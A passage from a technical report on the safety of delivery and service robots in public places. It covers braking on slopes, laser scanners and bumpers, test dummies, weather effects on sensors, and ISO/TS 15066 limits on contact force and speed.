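Downhill slopes and slippery ground lengthen the braking distance. On a slope of angle θ, gravity works against the brakes and reduces the deceleration by g × sin θ. On slippery ground, the wheels' grip limits the braking force. The table uses the delivery robot from the earlier examples, again driving at 1.5 m/s. The slippery surface has a friction coefficient of 0.15, between those of packed snow and ice.

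| Surface | Deceleration | Braking distance | Protective separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level and dry | 2.0 m/s² | 0.6 m | 2.6 m |
| Dry, 5% downhill | 1.5 m/s² | 0.7 m | 3.2 m |
| Dry, 10% downhill | 1.0 m/s² | 1.1 m | 4.3 m |
| Level and slippery | 1.5 m/s² | 0.8 m | 3.2 m |
| Slippery, 10% downhill | 0.5 m/s² | 2.3 m | 8.0 m |

This robot would not stop on a slippery slope steeper than 15%. Overspeed detection may also fail, because a sensor that counts wheel turns reads zero speed when the wheels lock and the robot slides.

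Sloping ground also reduces stability. If the pavement slopes down 10% towards the outside of the curve, the small truck with the tall load can turn at only about 1.0 m/s instead of 1.2. If its outer wheels drop off a 10-centimetre kerb, it can turn at only about 0.7 m/s.

The standard doesn't rule out outdoor use. According to TÜV Rheinland, the standard's normal climatic conditions go down to −20 °C outdoors and up to 40 °C for an hour at most. Outside these conditions, the designer has to carry out an additional assessment. The conditions cover only temperature and altitude, not how well a robot brakes on wet leaves.

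Overspeed detection and brakes are built into the robot, so they also work on a pavement. They can keep the robot within its set speed limit as long as its wheels grip, and the brakes still engage if the power fails. But they can't guarantee the stopping distance, which also depends on the ground, or ensure that a person has room to stand clear. In a warehouse, the site operator provides a suitable floor and enough room, and also controls who comes in.

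### Preparing a public place

A robot operator could survey the streets in advance, choose the wide and level ones, and program the robot to slow down or stay away elsewhere. Annex A of the draft for the next ISO 3691-4 provides something like a checklist. The contents DIN lists for it include clearances, pedestrian traffic, compatibility with the floor and foreseeable objects in the path.

This reply is strongest for things that don't move. A map can record a slope, a kerb or a narrow passage between a wall and a lamp post, and the operator can set a speed for each. Factories already do this. AUVA describes mobile robots that navigate by a scanned plan of the building, with forbidden areas blocked virtually in the central computer. It also advises clearly marking the elements on the map that cannot move. On a pavement, many of the objects that narrow the path, such as bicycles and bins,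 are movable, so last week's map may be wrong about them. The robot then has to detect the narrowing itself and slow down.

Geofencing, which keeps a robot inside a boundary drawn on a map, has two further limits. It does not keep people out, so it cannot turn a street into a restricted zone. It also relies on the robot's estimate of its position. AUVA puts the accuracy of current satellite positioning outdoors at a few centimetres, but accuracy in good conditions is a poor guide to how often the position is badly wrong, for instance beside tall buildings that block or reflect the signal. If a slow zone outside a school depends on the geofence, the failure rate of the positioning matters as much as that of the brakes. A sensible design would slow the robot whenever its position is uncertain.

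Shops and stations are easier to prepare than pavements because somebody owns the floor. A supermarket can keep its aisles level, dry and no narrower than a known width, and can close an aisle while a robot restocks it. Its customers would still be untrained, but it could recreate many of the other conditions found in a factory.

University campuses are perhaps the closest thing yet to a prepared outdoor public place. Tan and Guan report that Starship Technologies, the largest operator of delivery robots, has made over eight million deliveries, mostly on campuses, where the controlled environment reduces friction with regulators. This shows that such services can run at scale, but not how often they injure people. The best field data Tan and Guan found come from Gehrke and colleagues, who filmed 201 encounters between robots and pedestrians at Northern Arizona University and measured the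 time between one party leaving a spot and the other entering it. The average was about 2.8 seconds, but in roughly a fifth of encounters it was under 1.5 seconds, a common threshold for a dangerous conflict. Encounters were more frequent on narrower paths, and faster robots left shorter gaps. Both findings are consistent with tying speed to clearance, and they suggest that a campus is still less controlled than a warehouse.

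A city could go further and give robots their own lane, but according to Tan and Guan no city has yet built one on a public pavement. Their evidence comes from simulating a 50-metre stretch in more than 5,250 scenarios, with pavements from 1.8 to 4.2 metres wide and varying numbers of people and robots. They compared a painted lane with managed sharing, in which robots drive at no more than 1 m/s, stop for anyone within 1.5 metres to the side and number at most 15 an hour. Managed sharing came out best in 46% of scenarios. The painted lane came out best in 33%, mainly on pavements wider than 3.6 metres with many robots. A lane takes space from pedestrians, so it helps least on narrow pavements.

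These rankings are tentative. The model used encounters from only that one campus, and where the two options were close, only 40% to 46% of the random draws produced the same winner. The model also assumed that every robot always yields. On a 1.8-metre pavement, a 1.5-metre buffer covers the whole width beside the robot, so the robot would stop for everyone who came alongside and could easily freeze in place.

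Yielding reduced conflicts the most, while a speed cap alone could increase them, because a slower robot spends longer among pedestrians. It takes 50 seconds to cover the stretch at 1 m/s and 28 seconds at the usual 1.79 m/s. This result is based on time gaps, which don't measure how hard a collision would be, and the robot has less than a third of the kinetic energy at the lower speed. A cap might therefore cause more close encounters and still prevent serious injuries. The trade-off is milder in a warehouse, because the 0.3 m/s limit applies to short, marked stretches that trained staff can avoid.

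## Detecting people outdoors

A robot can slow down or stop for people only if it detects them. Driverless trucks mostly use a safety laser scanner, which detects people from a distance, and a pressure-sensitive bumper, which detects them on contact.

### Laser scanners

A laser scanner sends out pulses of infrared light and measures how long each one takes to return. Light reaches a person 4 metres away and comes back in about 27 billionths of a second. In most scanners, a rotating mirror sweeps the pulses around a horizontal plane just above the floor, so the scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. The designer draws a protective field on this plane, and the robot stops if something appears inside it.

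The lidar a robot navigates with works on the same principle, often with a longer range. But if an ordinary lidar or camera freezes, the robot's software may keep using the last image, which shows a clear path. A safety scanner tests itself continually to prevent this. It keeps two output signals on while the field is clear and switches them off if someone enters or a part fails. A broken cable also cuts the signal, and the robot stops if either signal is missing. The standard for these scanners, IEC 61496-3, comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's counterpart for electrical equipment. The latest edition (IEC, 2025) includes a catalogue of single faults for testing how a scanner responds to them.

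A safety scanner also has a known response time and failure rate. *outdoorScan3*, a product page from the German manufacturer SICK, gives its outdoor scanner's response time as 90 milliseconds or more, its performance level as d and its protective field as up to 4 metres. That field is long enough for the delivery robot in the earlier examples to detect a person walking towards it on level ground, which requires 2.6 metres. A runner requires 4.9 metres, so the field is too short unless the robot slows to about 1.2 m/s. On a dry 10% downhill slope, even a walker requires 4.3 metres.

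A sensor's suitability for a given job depends on its sensing method, its surroundings and its behaviour under faults, as well as its performance level, according to IEC's 2026 standard on choosing and placing such devices. If a type of sensor has no safety standard of its own, IEC considers its suitability as the sole protection "unknown". The standard covers industrial uses and people aged 14 and over.

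### Bumpers

A contact bumper is a collapsible strip or hoop on the front of the vehicle. When it hits something, it gives way and presses a switch that stops the vehicle. Under the US standard for driverless vehicles, the vehicle must stop while the bumper is still collapsing, before the vehicle's rigid body reaches the obstacle.

This limits the robot's speed. If the delivery robot's bumper can compress by 10 centimetres and its brakes engage 0.05 seconds after contact, it can drive at about 0.5 m/s at most. At 1.5 m/s, the bumper would need to compress by 64 centimetres, which is more than the width of many delivery robots.

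*Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development* (Norcross, Bostelman and Falco, 2015) reports bumper tests done at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology because the standards set force limits without describing how to test them. A polycarbonate bumper worked well in frontal collisions, with forces far below the limits, and at angles of up to about 30 degrees. It did much worse in collisions from the side. Less than 10 centimetres from the vehicle's body, it did not press its switch at any load within the test rig's limits. Another bumper gave unreliable results because its foam backing interfered with the switch.

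In a warehouse aisle most collisions would be frontal. On a pavement people also walk into the robot from the side, and the robot turns among them, so its bumper would need switches that respond to contact from every direction. A bumper works the same way in fog as in sunshine, whatever colour a person's clothes are, but it guarantees only that the robot stops soon after hitting someone.

### Test pieces and the people they represent

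To check whether a sensor detects people, testers use test pieces, which are simple shapes that stand in for a body. The standard sizes go back at least to EN 1525, the European standard that preceded ISO 3691-4. Norcross and colleagues describe two pieces. One is a cylinder 20 centimetres thick and 60 centimetres long that lies in the vehicle's path. The other stands upright and is 7 centimetres thick and 40 centimetres tall. The researchers assume the first represents the torso or thigh of someone lying down and the second a standing person's lower leg, though the standards do not explain this.

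Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, review the surfaces that the standards require. The two cylinders in ISO 3691-4 reflect only 2% to 6% of the light that hits them. IEC 61496-3 uses cylinders and cones for whole bodies, lower limbs and other body parts, and requires three coverings:

- a black material that reflects 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers
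- a white material that reflects 80% to 90%
- a retroreflective material, like the strips on a safety vest, which sends the light straight back to the scanner.

The black covering is the hardest to detect because it reflects about one forty-seventh as much light as the white one. The bright coverings test whether strong reflections confuse the receiver.

These tests are demanding on a sensor's optics, but they cover a small range of bodies. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that industrial test pieces are designed for detecting one person at a time, a healthy working adult who has been briefed on the risks. EN 1525 excluded trucks in areas open to "persons unaware of the hazards", according to NBN's Belgian catalogue entry *Safety of industrial trucks*.

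The scanner in the table has a scanning plane 15 centimetres above the ground, and its maker guarantees that it detects objects at least 7 centimetres wide. The body and object sizes are rough estimates.

| Person or object | What crosses the plane | Is detection guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | Lower legs, about 8 cm thick | Yes |
| Standing toddler | Lower legs, about 5 cm thick | No |
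| Adult lying down | Torso, about 20 cm deep | Yes |
| Toddler lying down | Possibly nothing, because the chest is about 12 cm deep | No |
| White cane | A shaft 1 to 2 cm thick | No |
| Wheelchair | Wheels, footrests and thin tubes | Partly |
| Pram | Wheels and thin tubes, with the baby above the plane | Partly |
| Standing dog | Legs, about 3 cm thick | No |

A scanner may well detect objects smaller than the minimum size it is guaranteed to detect, so the robot would often stop for the toddler. A finer scanner would help with the toddler but not with the cane, because IEC 61496-3 covers only devices whose smallest detectable object is between 3 and 20 centimetres. The part of a wheelchair nearest the robot may be a thin tube, in which case the robot starts braking only when a wheel or a leg enters the field.

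Uneven ground causes further problems. When a robot on level ground reaches the top of a 10% downhill slope, its sensing plane is about 41 centimetres above the ground 2.6 metres ahead, high enough to pass over an adult lying there. At the bottom of a 10% uphill slope, the plane hits the ground 1.5 metres up the slope, and the robot stops because it detects the pavement as an obstacle. A warehouse floor is level enough to avoid both problems.

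Car makers use more lifelike targets. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) specifies adult and child dummies for testing systems such as automatic emergency brakes, but their clothing reflects 40% to 60% of infrared light, so a laser scanner detects them far more easily than dark trousers. In *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*, Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues (2021) combined the two approaches to test sensors for farm robots. They dressed a dummy of a six- or seven-year-old child in black cotton that reflected less than 2%. This dummy probably suits tests of pavement robots better than either original target, although testing whether a robot detects toddlers or wheelchair users would require other dummies.

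### Rain, fog and sun

IEC 61496-3 contains no requirements or tests for outdoor use. The technical specification IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019) defines environmental influences and tests for indoor and outdoor sensors, and mentions public places such as metro stations. According to PresseBox's *New test basis for outdoor applications*, manufacturers previously had no easy way to show that a scanner worked reliably in fog, rain or snow. SICK's outdoor scanner was certified on this new test basis.

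Two trade press articles give the manufacturer's weather limits for the Outdoorscan 3 safety laser scanner. Process Technology Online's *Safety laser scanner Outdoorscan 3 for outdoor use* reports that it works without errors in sunlight of up to 40,000 lux and filters out rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. Vision Systems Design's *Safety laser scanner from SICK designed for outdoor applications* reports that it triggers a safe stop when fog cuts visibility below 50 metres.

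Direct summer sun can reach about 100,000 lux, so a bright day may exceed the first limit, depending on where the light falls. Ten millimetres an hour is heavy rain, but a cloudburst is heavier. The manufacturer expects the scanner to work within these limits, but doesn't state how often it would miss a person under those conditions.

Fog weakens the scanner's signal and adds false ones. If visibility is defined as the distance over which 5% of the light remains, fog with 50 metres of visibility removes about 38% of the light on its way to a person 4 metres away and back. A scanner designed to detect black trousers can probably cope with that loss. Fog droplets also reflect light, which is a harder problem because the scanner may mistake the fog for an object or filter out a weak reflection from a real person.

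Raindrops and snowflakes also cause false stops. A robot can ignore them by stopping only when something appears in the same place in several sweeps in a row, because a raindrop will have moved on. However, if each sweep takes 40 milliseconds, requiring eight detections instead of two delays the response by 0.24 seconds. When the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and a person is walking towards it, this delay adds 0.74 metres to the protective separation distance.

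Waiting for several detections also makes misses more likely. If each sweep independently detects a person with probability p, the chance that M sweeps in a row all detect the person is p^M. With p = 0.99, this is 98% for two sweeps and 92% for eight. The scanner will usually succeed a few sweeps later, but by then the person is closer. IEC 61496-3 has an annex on this relationship, with values of M up to 50.

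Dirt on the scanner's window affects it much as fog does, except that the dirt stays there. Safety scanners normally monitor the window and stop the robot when too little light gets through, so splashes from puddles are more likely to leave a robot stranded than to make it miss a person.

SICK also sells a system that adjusts a vehicle's speed to the weather, which Food & Beverage Industry News describes as a way to keep vehicles available in rain and snow. The idea also suits pavements, because a slower robot needs a smaller field, and fewer raindrops fall inside it. But the product page limits the scanner to "industrial environments (indoors and outdoors)", so the outdoor rating covers the weather in a factory yard but not use around the public.

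Meltebrink and colleagues could not schedule the weather, so they built a test stand on a working farm to run day and night for a year. It moves sensors at up to 2 m/s and a dark child dummy at up to 2.3 m/s, while a weather station and a visibility meter record the conditions. The stand maps where each sensor detects the dummy and how that area changes. It was built for 15 sensor systems from eight manufacturers, including lidar, radar, ultrasound and cameras. The dummy cannot move as fast as a child running at full speed, which Meltebrink and colleagues put at about 3.5 m/s for five-year-olds.

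IEC is now turning the 2019 specification into a full standard. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), a draft issued through Slovenia's standards body, includes limits on the loss of detection caused by environmental interference, and an annex on the size and behaviour of children. IEC notes in the draft's scope that sensors in public settings may also need to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. This is a real change from the factory standards. If the limits are approved in the vote, the standard would separately limit some of the detection lapses that occur in conditions the performance level does not account for.

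### Sensors that cover a volume

A sensor that monitors a volume instead of a plane could detect the baby in the pram and the body of the dog. IEC 61496-3 covers 3D laser scanners, and IEC issued technical specifications for stereo cameras in 2022 and for radar in 2023. Manufacturers can therefore get a 3D sensor safety-rated, but the 2025 edition of IEC 61496-3 still excludes outdoor tests.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide for factories, advises leaving a gap between the monitored volume and the floor, because measurement errors would otherwise make the sensor treat the floor as an obstacle. However, people can get into this gap. In a field test with 43 pupils aged 14 or over, 41 crawled under a volume that began 30 centimetres above the floor. At 25 centimetres, 30 out of 41 did, and at 20 centimetres only one did. A younger child would fit through a lower gap, and the designer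 may need to leave a higher one outdoors because pavements are rough.

The required distance also depends on the smallest object the sensor can detect. DGUV gives an example with a fixed robot arm, a response time of 0.3 seconds and a person walking towards the robot. A sensor that can detect objects as thin as 5.5 centimetres, about the thickness of a forearm, requires a distance of 0.97 metres. If the sensor detects only objects at least 7 centimetres thick, the distance rises to 1.45 metres, because someone could reach in with a whole arm before the sensor responded.

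### Cameras that recognise people

A laser scanner measures where a surface is but cannot identify what it belongs to. Software trained on many images can recognise a pram, a dog on a lead or a person half hidden behind a parked car. It can also help with hazards that distance alone does not reveal. Memmesheimer and colleagues give the examples of a litter-collecting robot that picks up someone's medical supplies or knocks over a charcoal grill.

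Failure rates cover only parts that break down at random, so they are poorly suited to trained detection networks. A network that misses a child in a costume has not broken down. It will probably miss the same child in the next frame, and so will every other robot with the same software. A network that missed people in 1% of frames at random would almost never miss someone in ten frames in a row, but if the costume is the cause, it may miss the child in all ten.

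Testing can measure the miss rate directly, but it takes millions of tests. Suppose a robot has to stop for someone ten times an hour and may miss a person no more than once in a million hours, the upper limit for performance level d. That allows at most one miss in ten million encounters. To show this with 95% confidence, the robot would have to complete about 30 million independent encounters without a miss. A fleet of 10,000 robots could collect that many in a month, but only by driving among the public before anyone knew the rate. A software update could invalidate the result.

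Existing tests are far smaller. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) apply to visual systems that distinguish people from objects, for example on construction machines. A test person stands or kneels in at least 20 places, with and without a high-visibility vest, and is then partly hidden in at least ten more. The system must detect the person every time and never mistake a cylinder for a person. The minimum programme is roughly 150 trials. A system that passed them all could still miss about 2% of people in similar conditions.

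The test person must be between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall, so a system can pass without being tested with a young child. The test does not require anyone to lie down, and it takes place without heavy rain or fog. These choices are reasonable for a system that warns a driver on a building site, but would be poor for a robot that decides by itself whether to stop in front of a nursery.

IEC 61496-3 does not cover what is needed for "complex classification or differentiation" of objects. The draft of IEC 62998-1 covers sensors that classify people and objects, and it links their performance classes to the existing performance levels. A manufacturer would still need evidence that a trained network reaches its claimed performance class.

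A workable compromise is to let the trained system make the robot more careful but never less careful. It could slow the robot when it recognises a child or a white cane, while the safety scanner keeps its full protective field. A mistake by the trained system then cannot reduce the protection the scanner guarantees. But people the scanner doesn't reliably detect, such as a toddler lying down, still depend on a system with no proven failure rate.

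### Failures in a large fleet

Even a low failure rate adds up in a large fleet. If the fleet in the earlier example had 10,000 robots instead of 1,000, each still running ten hours a day, it would run 36.5 million hours a year. Performance level d would allow it up to about 36 dangerous failures a year, or one every ten days. At the lowest failure rate in that level, it would have about four a year.

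Such a failure injures someone only if they are in the robot's way before the fault is noticed, fail to avoid the robot, and are hit hard enough to be hurt. How often this happens depends heavily on the place.

The table gives the number of collisions a year from 36.5 failures. It assumes that people avoid nine out of ten collisions with a robot that fails to stop, and that the operator withdraws the robot after its first collision or when someone notices the fault. All the inputs except the failure rate are invented.

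| Place | How often a robot needs to stop for someone | Fault noticed after one minute | Fault noticed after five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet warehouse | Once in ten hours | 0.006 | 1.8 |
| Busy pavement | Ten times an hour | 0.6 | 36 |

Checking the trucks once a shift is enough to find most faults in the warehouse before they cause a collision, but a fault on the pavement that goes unnoticed for five hours almost certainly leads to one. Finding faults quickly therefore prevents more collisions on the pavement than a better performance level would. Equipment ten times as reliable would cut the 36 collisions to about four, while noticing each fault within a minute would cut them to less than one.

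These figures exclude every case in which the equipment works but still doesn't detect the person. The robots in this fleet would need to stop for someone 365 million times a year. If the sensors missed one person in ten million, the robots would fail to stop another 36 times a year.

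## Limits on the force of contact

A robot that must stop before it reaches anyone makes slow progress in a crowd, and it can still hit a person its sensors miss. Power and force limiting allows contact but caps the force and pressure. This guarantees that a bump won't injure anyone, as long as the conditions behind the limits hold.

ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the body part can recoil or pull away from the robot, as when a delivery robot bumps a shin in the middle of a pavement. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp the body part against something else, as when it presses a shin against a wall.

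The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 made this method binding for industrial robots, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). The limit values are in an informative annex, which is not binding. A designer could presumably use other values, but would have to justify them.

### Where the limits come from

Zanella and colleagues trace the limits to pain tests at the University of Mainz and to earlier recommendations from Germany's accident insurers. DGUV confirms that the Mainz results were used to develop ISO/TS 15066.

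*Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) describes the Mainz tests. The team recruited 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in metalworking firms. A machine pressed a blunt probe with a surface of about 1.9 square centimetres against 29 points on the body. At most points the force rose by 5 newtons (N) a second. One newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram bar of chocolate. Participants pressed a button when the pressure became painful, and the probe withdrew. The team measured each point three times.

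Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the chewing muscle, half the participants felt pain by 15 N, and the middle 80% ranged from 9 to 26 N. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 N and the range was 35 to 102 N. Women felt pain at lower forces than men, metalworkers mostly tolerated more force than the other participants, and age made little difference. The 12,047 measurements caused only 16 small bruises, on ten people, none in the first round. Muttray and colleagues conclude that the onset of pain is a safe limit for clamping forces on healthy people.

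The insurers' earlier recommendations came from a literature review and were meant to prevent bleeding wounds, broken bones and lasting damage to the skeleton, so they could allow forces that cause pain. Some of the force limits in ISO/TS 15066 are probably based more on these recommendations than on the Mainz tests, because the limits are well above the forces that hurt people in Mainz. For example, the limit for the face is 65 N, more than four times the median force that caused pain at the chewing muscle. A robot that stays within the force limit could still hurt someone if it touches them with something as small as the Mainz probe. ISO also limits pressure, which matters most for small contact areas.

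The Mainz tests covered only slow, steady pressure. For contact lasting less than half a second, ISO allows twice the force, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. But the limit for the face, skull and forehead stays the same however short the contact.

The values below come from the body model in ISO/TS 15066, as Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) reproduce it in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*. The column for brief contact applies the doubling rule.

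| Body part | Sustained force | Brief force | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg |

Stiffness is the force needed to press the tissue in by one millimetre. Effective mass is the share of a body's mass that takes part in the collision. It is small for a hand because the wrist and arm let the hand move away. For the lower leg, ISO uses the mass of the whole body, on the grounds that a standing person's leg cannot recoil.

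### From a force to a speed

A collision is over too quickly for most robots to control its force as it happens, so the designer limits the robot's speed beforehand. To convert a force limit into a speed limit, ISO treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the tissue. The robot, with effective mass m_R, moves at speed v and hits a stationary body part with effective mass m_H.

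1. The robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force at its highest. Momentum stays the same throughout, so the shared speed is v × m_R / (m_R + m_H).
2. The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is ½μv², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H). This μ is the reduced mass, which is always less than the lighter of the two masses.
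3. The missing energy is in the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F² / (2k).
4. Setting ½μv² equal to F² / (2k) and solving for v gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit F:

v = F / √(μk)

ISO derives the formula by assuming that the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

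The Franka Emika Panda, a light robot arm, has an effective mass of about 5.5 kg under ISO's rule. If it hits someone's chest, the reduced mass is 5.5 × 40 / 45.5, or about 4.8 kg. The chest's stiffness is 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m, so the highest permitted speed is 280 / √(4.8 × 25,000), or about 0.8 m/s. The same calculation gives about 1.4 m/s for a hand that is free to move, but only 0.15 m/s for the face.

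Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot that can't tell which part of the body it might hit must be designed as if it might hit the face. At a workbench, the designer can often arrange the task so that the arm stays well below head height. That is harder at a shop counter, where a child's face may be level with an adult's hands.

### A 60 kg delivery robot

The formula gives a much lower permitted speed for a heavy robot. Suppose a delivery robot weighs 60 kg with its load and hits an adult's lower leg head-on. All of the robot's mass contributes to the impact, so the reduced mass is 60 × 75 / 135, or 33.3 kg. The permitted speed is 260 / √(33.3 × 60,000), or 0.18 m/s. The permitted speed is 0.36 m/s for the chest, which the robot might hit if someone were sitting on the ground.

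At 0.18 m/s, a delivery 500 metres away takes about 45 minutes. Making the robot lighter helps only a little. A 20 kg robot could strike a shin at 0.27 m/s and stay within the limit, but at 1.5 m/s, the speed in the earlier examples, the robot would have to weigh about half a kilogram.

A robot driving at 1.5 m/s needs almost as much distance to slow to the permitted contact speed of 0.18 m/s as it needs to stop when someone gets in the way. With brakes that slow it by 2 m/s², it covers less than a centimetre between 0.18 m/s and standstill. A robot with enough room to slow to a permitted contact speed therefore nearly always has enough room to stop. For a vehicle of this weight, power and force limiting is no substitute for detecting people in time.

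The speed in the formula is the relative speed of the robot and the person. Someone who walks into a parked robot at 1.6 m/s exceeds the limit several times over, as they would if they walked into a bollard. The contact limits can't prevent this.

### Clamping

ISO lowers the force limit for sustained contact but, as Zanella and colleagues note, leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the calculation still allows the body part to recoil. They argue that the designer should treat a trapped body part as immovable, which amounts to giving it infinite mass. The reduced mass then equals the robot's own effective mass, and the permitted speed falls further:

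v = F / √(m_R × k)

The table gives both speeds for the arm and the delivery robot. The limit for brief contact applies when the body part is free to recoil, and the limit for sustained contact applies when it is trapped.

| Body part | 5.5 kg arm, free to recoil | 5.5 kg arm, trapped | 60 kg robot, free to recoil | 60 kg robot, trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
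| Chest | 0.81 m/s | 0.38 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 1.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s | 1.33 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
| Lower legs | 0.47 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

In experiments, the force of a collision also depends heavily on whether the body part can move. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports 2,250 collision measurements with three robot arms and a device that imitates a human hand. With one of the arms, a conventional industrial model weighing about 250 kg, the force stayed below 280 N at speeds of up to 0.6 m/s when the device could slide away, even without padding. When the device was fixed, at speeds above 0.3 m/s and even with a padded sensor that triggered a stop, the force at one position exceeded 500 N, the most the device could measure.

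A factory can remove many of the places where a robot might trap someone, or keep the robot away from those places. On a pavement, a robot can trap someone against the walls, parked cars, railings and other people all around. An operator who can't rule this out would have to use the lower speeds, at which a 60 kg robot barely moves.

The standard is also unclear about short blows to a trapped body part. In *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out that the standard first distinguishes quasi-static from transient contact by whether the person can recoil, but later brings in how long the contact lasts. Suppose a robot pins someone's shin against a wall and backs away within half a second. The contact is quasi-static by the first definition, so the limit is 130 N. A designer who goes by duration could call it transient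 and allow 260 N. Kirschner and colleagues cite a published industry guide that appears to do this.

### Other assumptions in the model

The spring in the model has the same stiffness however far the robot presses in. This is reasonable near the limits, where 260 N compresses the shin by about 4 millimetres. At 1.5 m/s, the model predicts a force of about 2,100 N and a compression of 35 millimetres, but the shin can't compress that far because the bone lies just under the skin. The formula can therefore show that such a collision is far over the limit, but it can't predict the actual force.

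The effective mass assumed for the leg is probably too high for someone walking, because each leg swings freely for part of every step. If only 5 kg of a swinging leg were involved in the collision, the delivery robot could strike it at about 0.49 m/s and stay within the limit. But the robot can't control whether it hits a swinging leg or the one bearing the person's weight.

ISO calculates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. This suits an arm on a fixed base, where the parts near the base hardly move. Applied to a 60 kg vehicle, the rule could give an effective mass of as little as 30 kg and a permitted speed of 0.23 m/s for contact with the lower leg. That speed is a quarter too high for a head-on collision, in which the vehicle's full mass takes part. If the robot strikes with its front corner, it can turn as it hits, and roughly half the mass would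 take part for a robot 0.55 metres wide and 0.7 metres long.

The rule is crude even for arms. An arm's effective mass depends on its posture and on the direction of the blow. Kirschner and colleagues calculated 2.9 kg for the Franka arm in their test position, about half what the rule gives. But in some collisions that Svarny and colleagues measured, an arm with a calculated effective mass of 12.5 kg struck as if its effective mass were 60 kg. They suggest that the way the controller moves the arm during the collision adds to the force. A delivery robot whose motors keep driving after it hits someone would probably have the same problem.

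Kirschner and colleagues tested the formula on four commercial arms by driving each one into a fixed device that imitates a hand. They chose speeds that should have produced a force of about 280 N, assuming that the hand couldn't move. The arms produced 289 to 427 N with the device in a central position and 228 to 292 N with it further out. For the Franka arm, using the more exact effective mass permitted a higher speed, which raised the force to 413 N in the central position.

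The formula can also be too strict. In some tests by Svarny and colleagues, an arm could move at up to four times the speed that ISO's formula permits without exceeding the force limit. Svarny's and Kirschner's teams both conclude that designers need to measure the force on the actual robot. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that this takes more than five hours for three contact points and two parts of the body. In a factory, this is expensive because the designer has to repeat the measurements whenever the workplace changes. The operator of a pavement robot can measure its force on a test device but cannot test every place where the robot might trap someone.

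### Edges and corners

ISO's limits are for blunt contact. A small or sharp surface concentrates the force, so less force causes pain. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites impact tests on the shoulder muscle in which the pain threshold was about 272 N for a cylinder but 168 N for a wedge. These figures are 75th percentiles, so three quarters of the people tested felt pain at a lower force. The survey found no standard that deals with a robot's fingers pinching or crushing someone, which matters for any shop robot with human-like hands.

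Zanella and colleagues say that the force limits typically assume a contact area of no more than one square centimetre, so a robot with twice the contact area could move twice as fast. This is hard to reconcile with the Mainz results, where nine in ten participants felt pain at the chewing muscle by 26 N with a probe of nearly two square centimetres. At 65 N, contact with one square centimetre of cheek would hurt almost anyone. A rounded front may be necessary just to make the existing limits painless, and if so, it is a poor reason to raise the speed.

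The best evidence on cuts comes from animal tissue. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) used pigs' feet in place of human hands. They hung each foot on a pendulum, so it could recoil, and struck it with a second pendulum carrying a metal wedge, a sharp corner or the edge of a thin sheet. The striking pendulum had an effective mass of about 3 to 9 kg, similar to that of a light robot arm. Nearly half of the 720 impacts, at speeds of up to 2 m/s, cut the skin.

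Below 0.5 m/s there were almost no cuts except from the sharp corner, which cut the skin in about one in six impacts when the foot was attached to the heavier of two simulated arms. Pig skin differs in thickness from human skin, and none of the tests involved anything as heavy as a delivery robot. The results still suggest that a slow robot can injure someone with an exposed corner, so the maker should round off lids, hinges and brackets before relying on a force limit.

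### Padding

Soft padding spreads a blow over more time and a larger area. The pads that Svarny and colleagues tested are airtight cushions with pressure sensors inside, so they can also trigger a stop. When the device struck by the robot could recoil, padding lowered the peak force by 40% to 46%, whether or not the sensors were on. When the device was fixed, padding alone lowered the force by about 6% on one arm and by 26% to 32% on another. Connecting the sensors to the first arm's emergency stop raised the reduction to 56%. Padding therefore works best when a person can recoil, which is the less dangerous kind of contact, and a trapped person also needs the robot to stop quickly.

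Svarny and colleagues extend ISO's formula to include the energy that the pad absorbs:

v = √(F² / (kμ) + d² × k_s / μ)

Here d is how far the pad can compress and k_s is its stiffness. Their pad compresses by 16 mm and has a stiffness of 3 N/mm. Under the limit for the first half second, it raises the permitted speed of one arm against a trapped hand from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s. On the delivery robot, the same pad would raise the permitted speed for the lower leg from 0.18 to 0.24 m/s.

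A thicker pad could absorb more of the impact. The following figures assume an ideal pad that acts as a spring and reaches exactly 260 N when fully compressed. Real foam can't compress to zero thickness, so a real pad would have to be thicker than these figures.

| Speed at contact | Compression needed to protect a shin |
|---|---|
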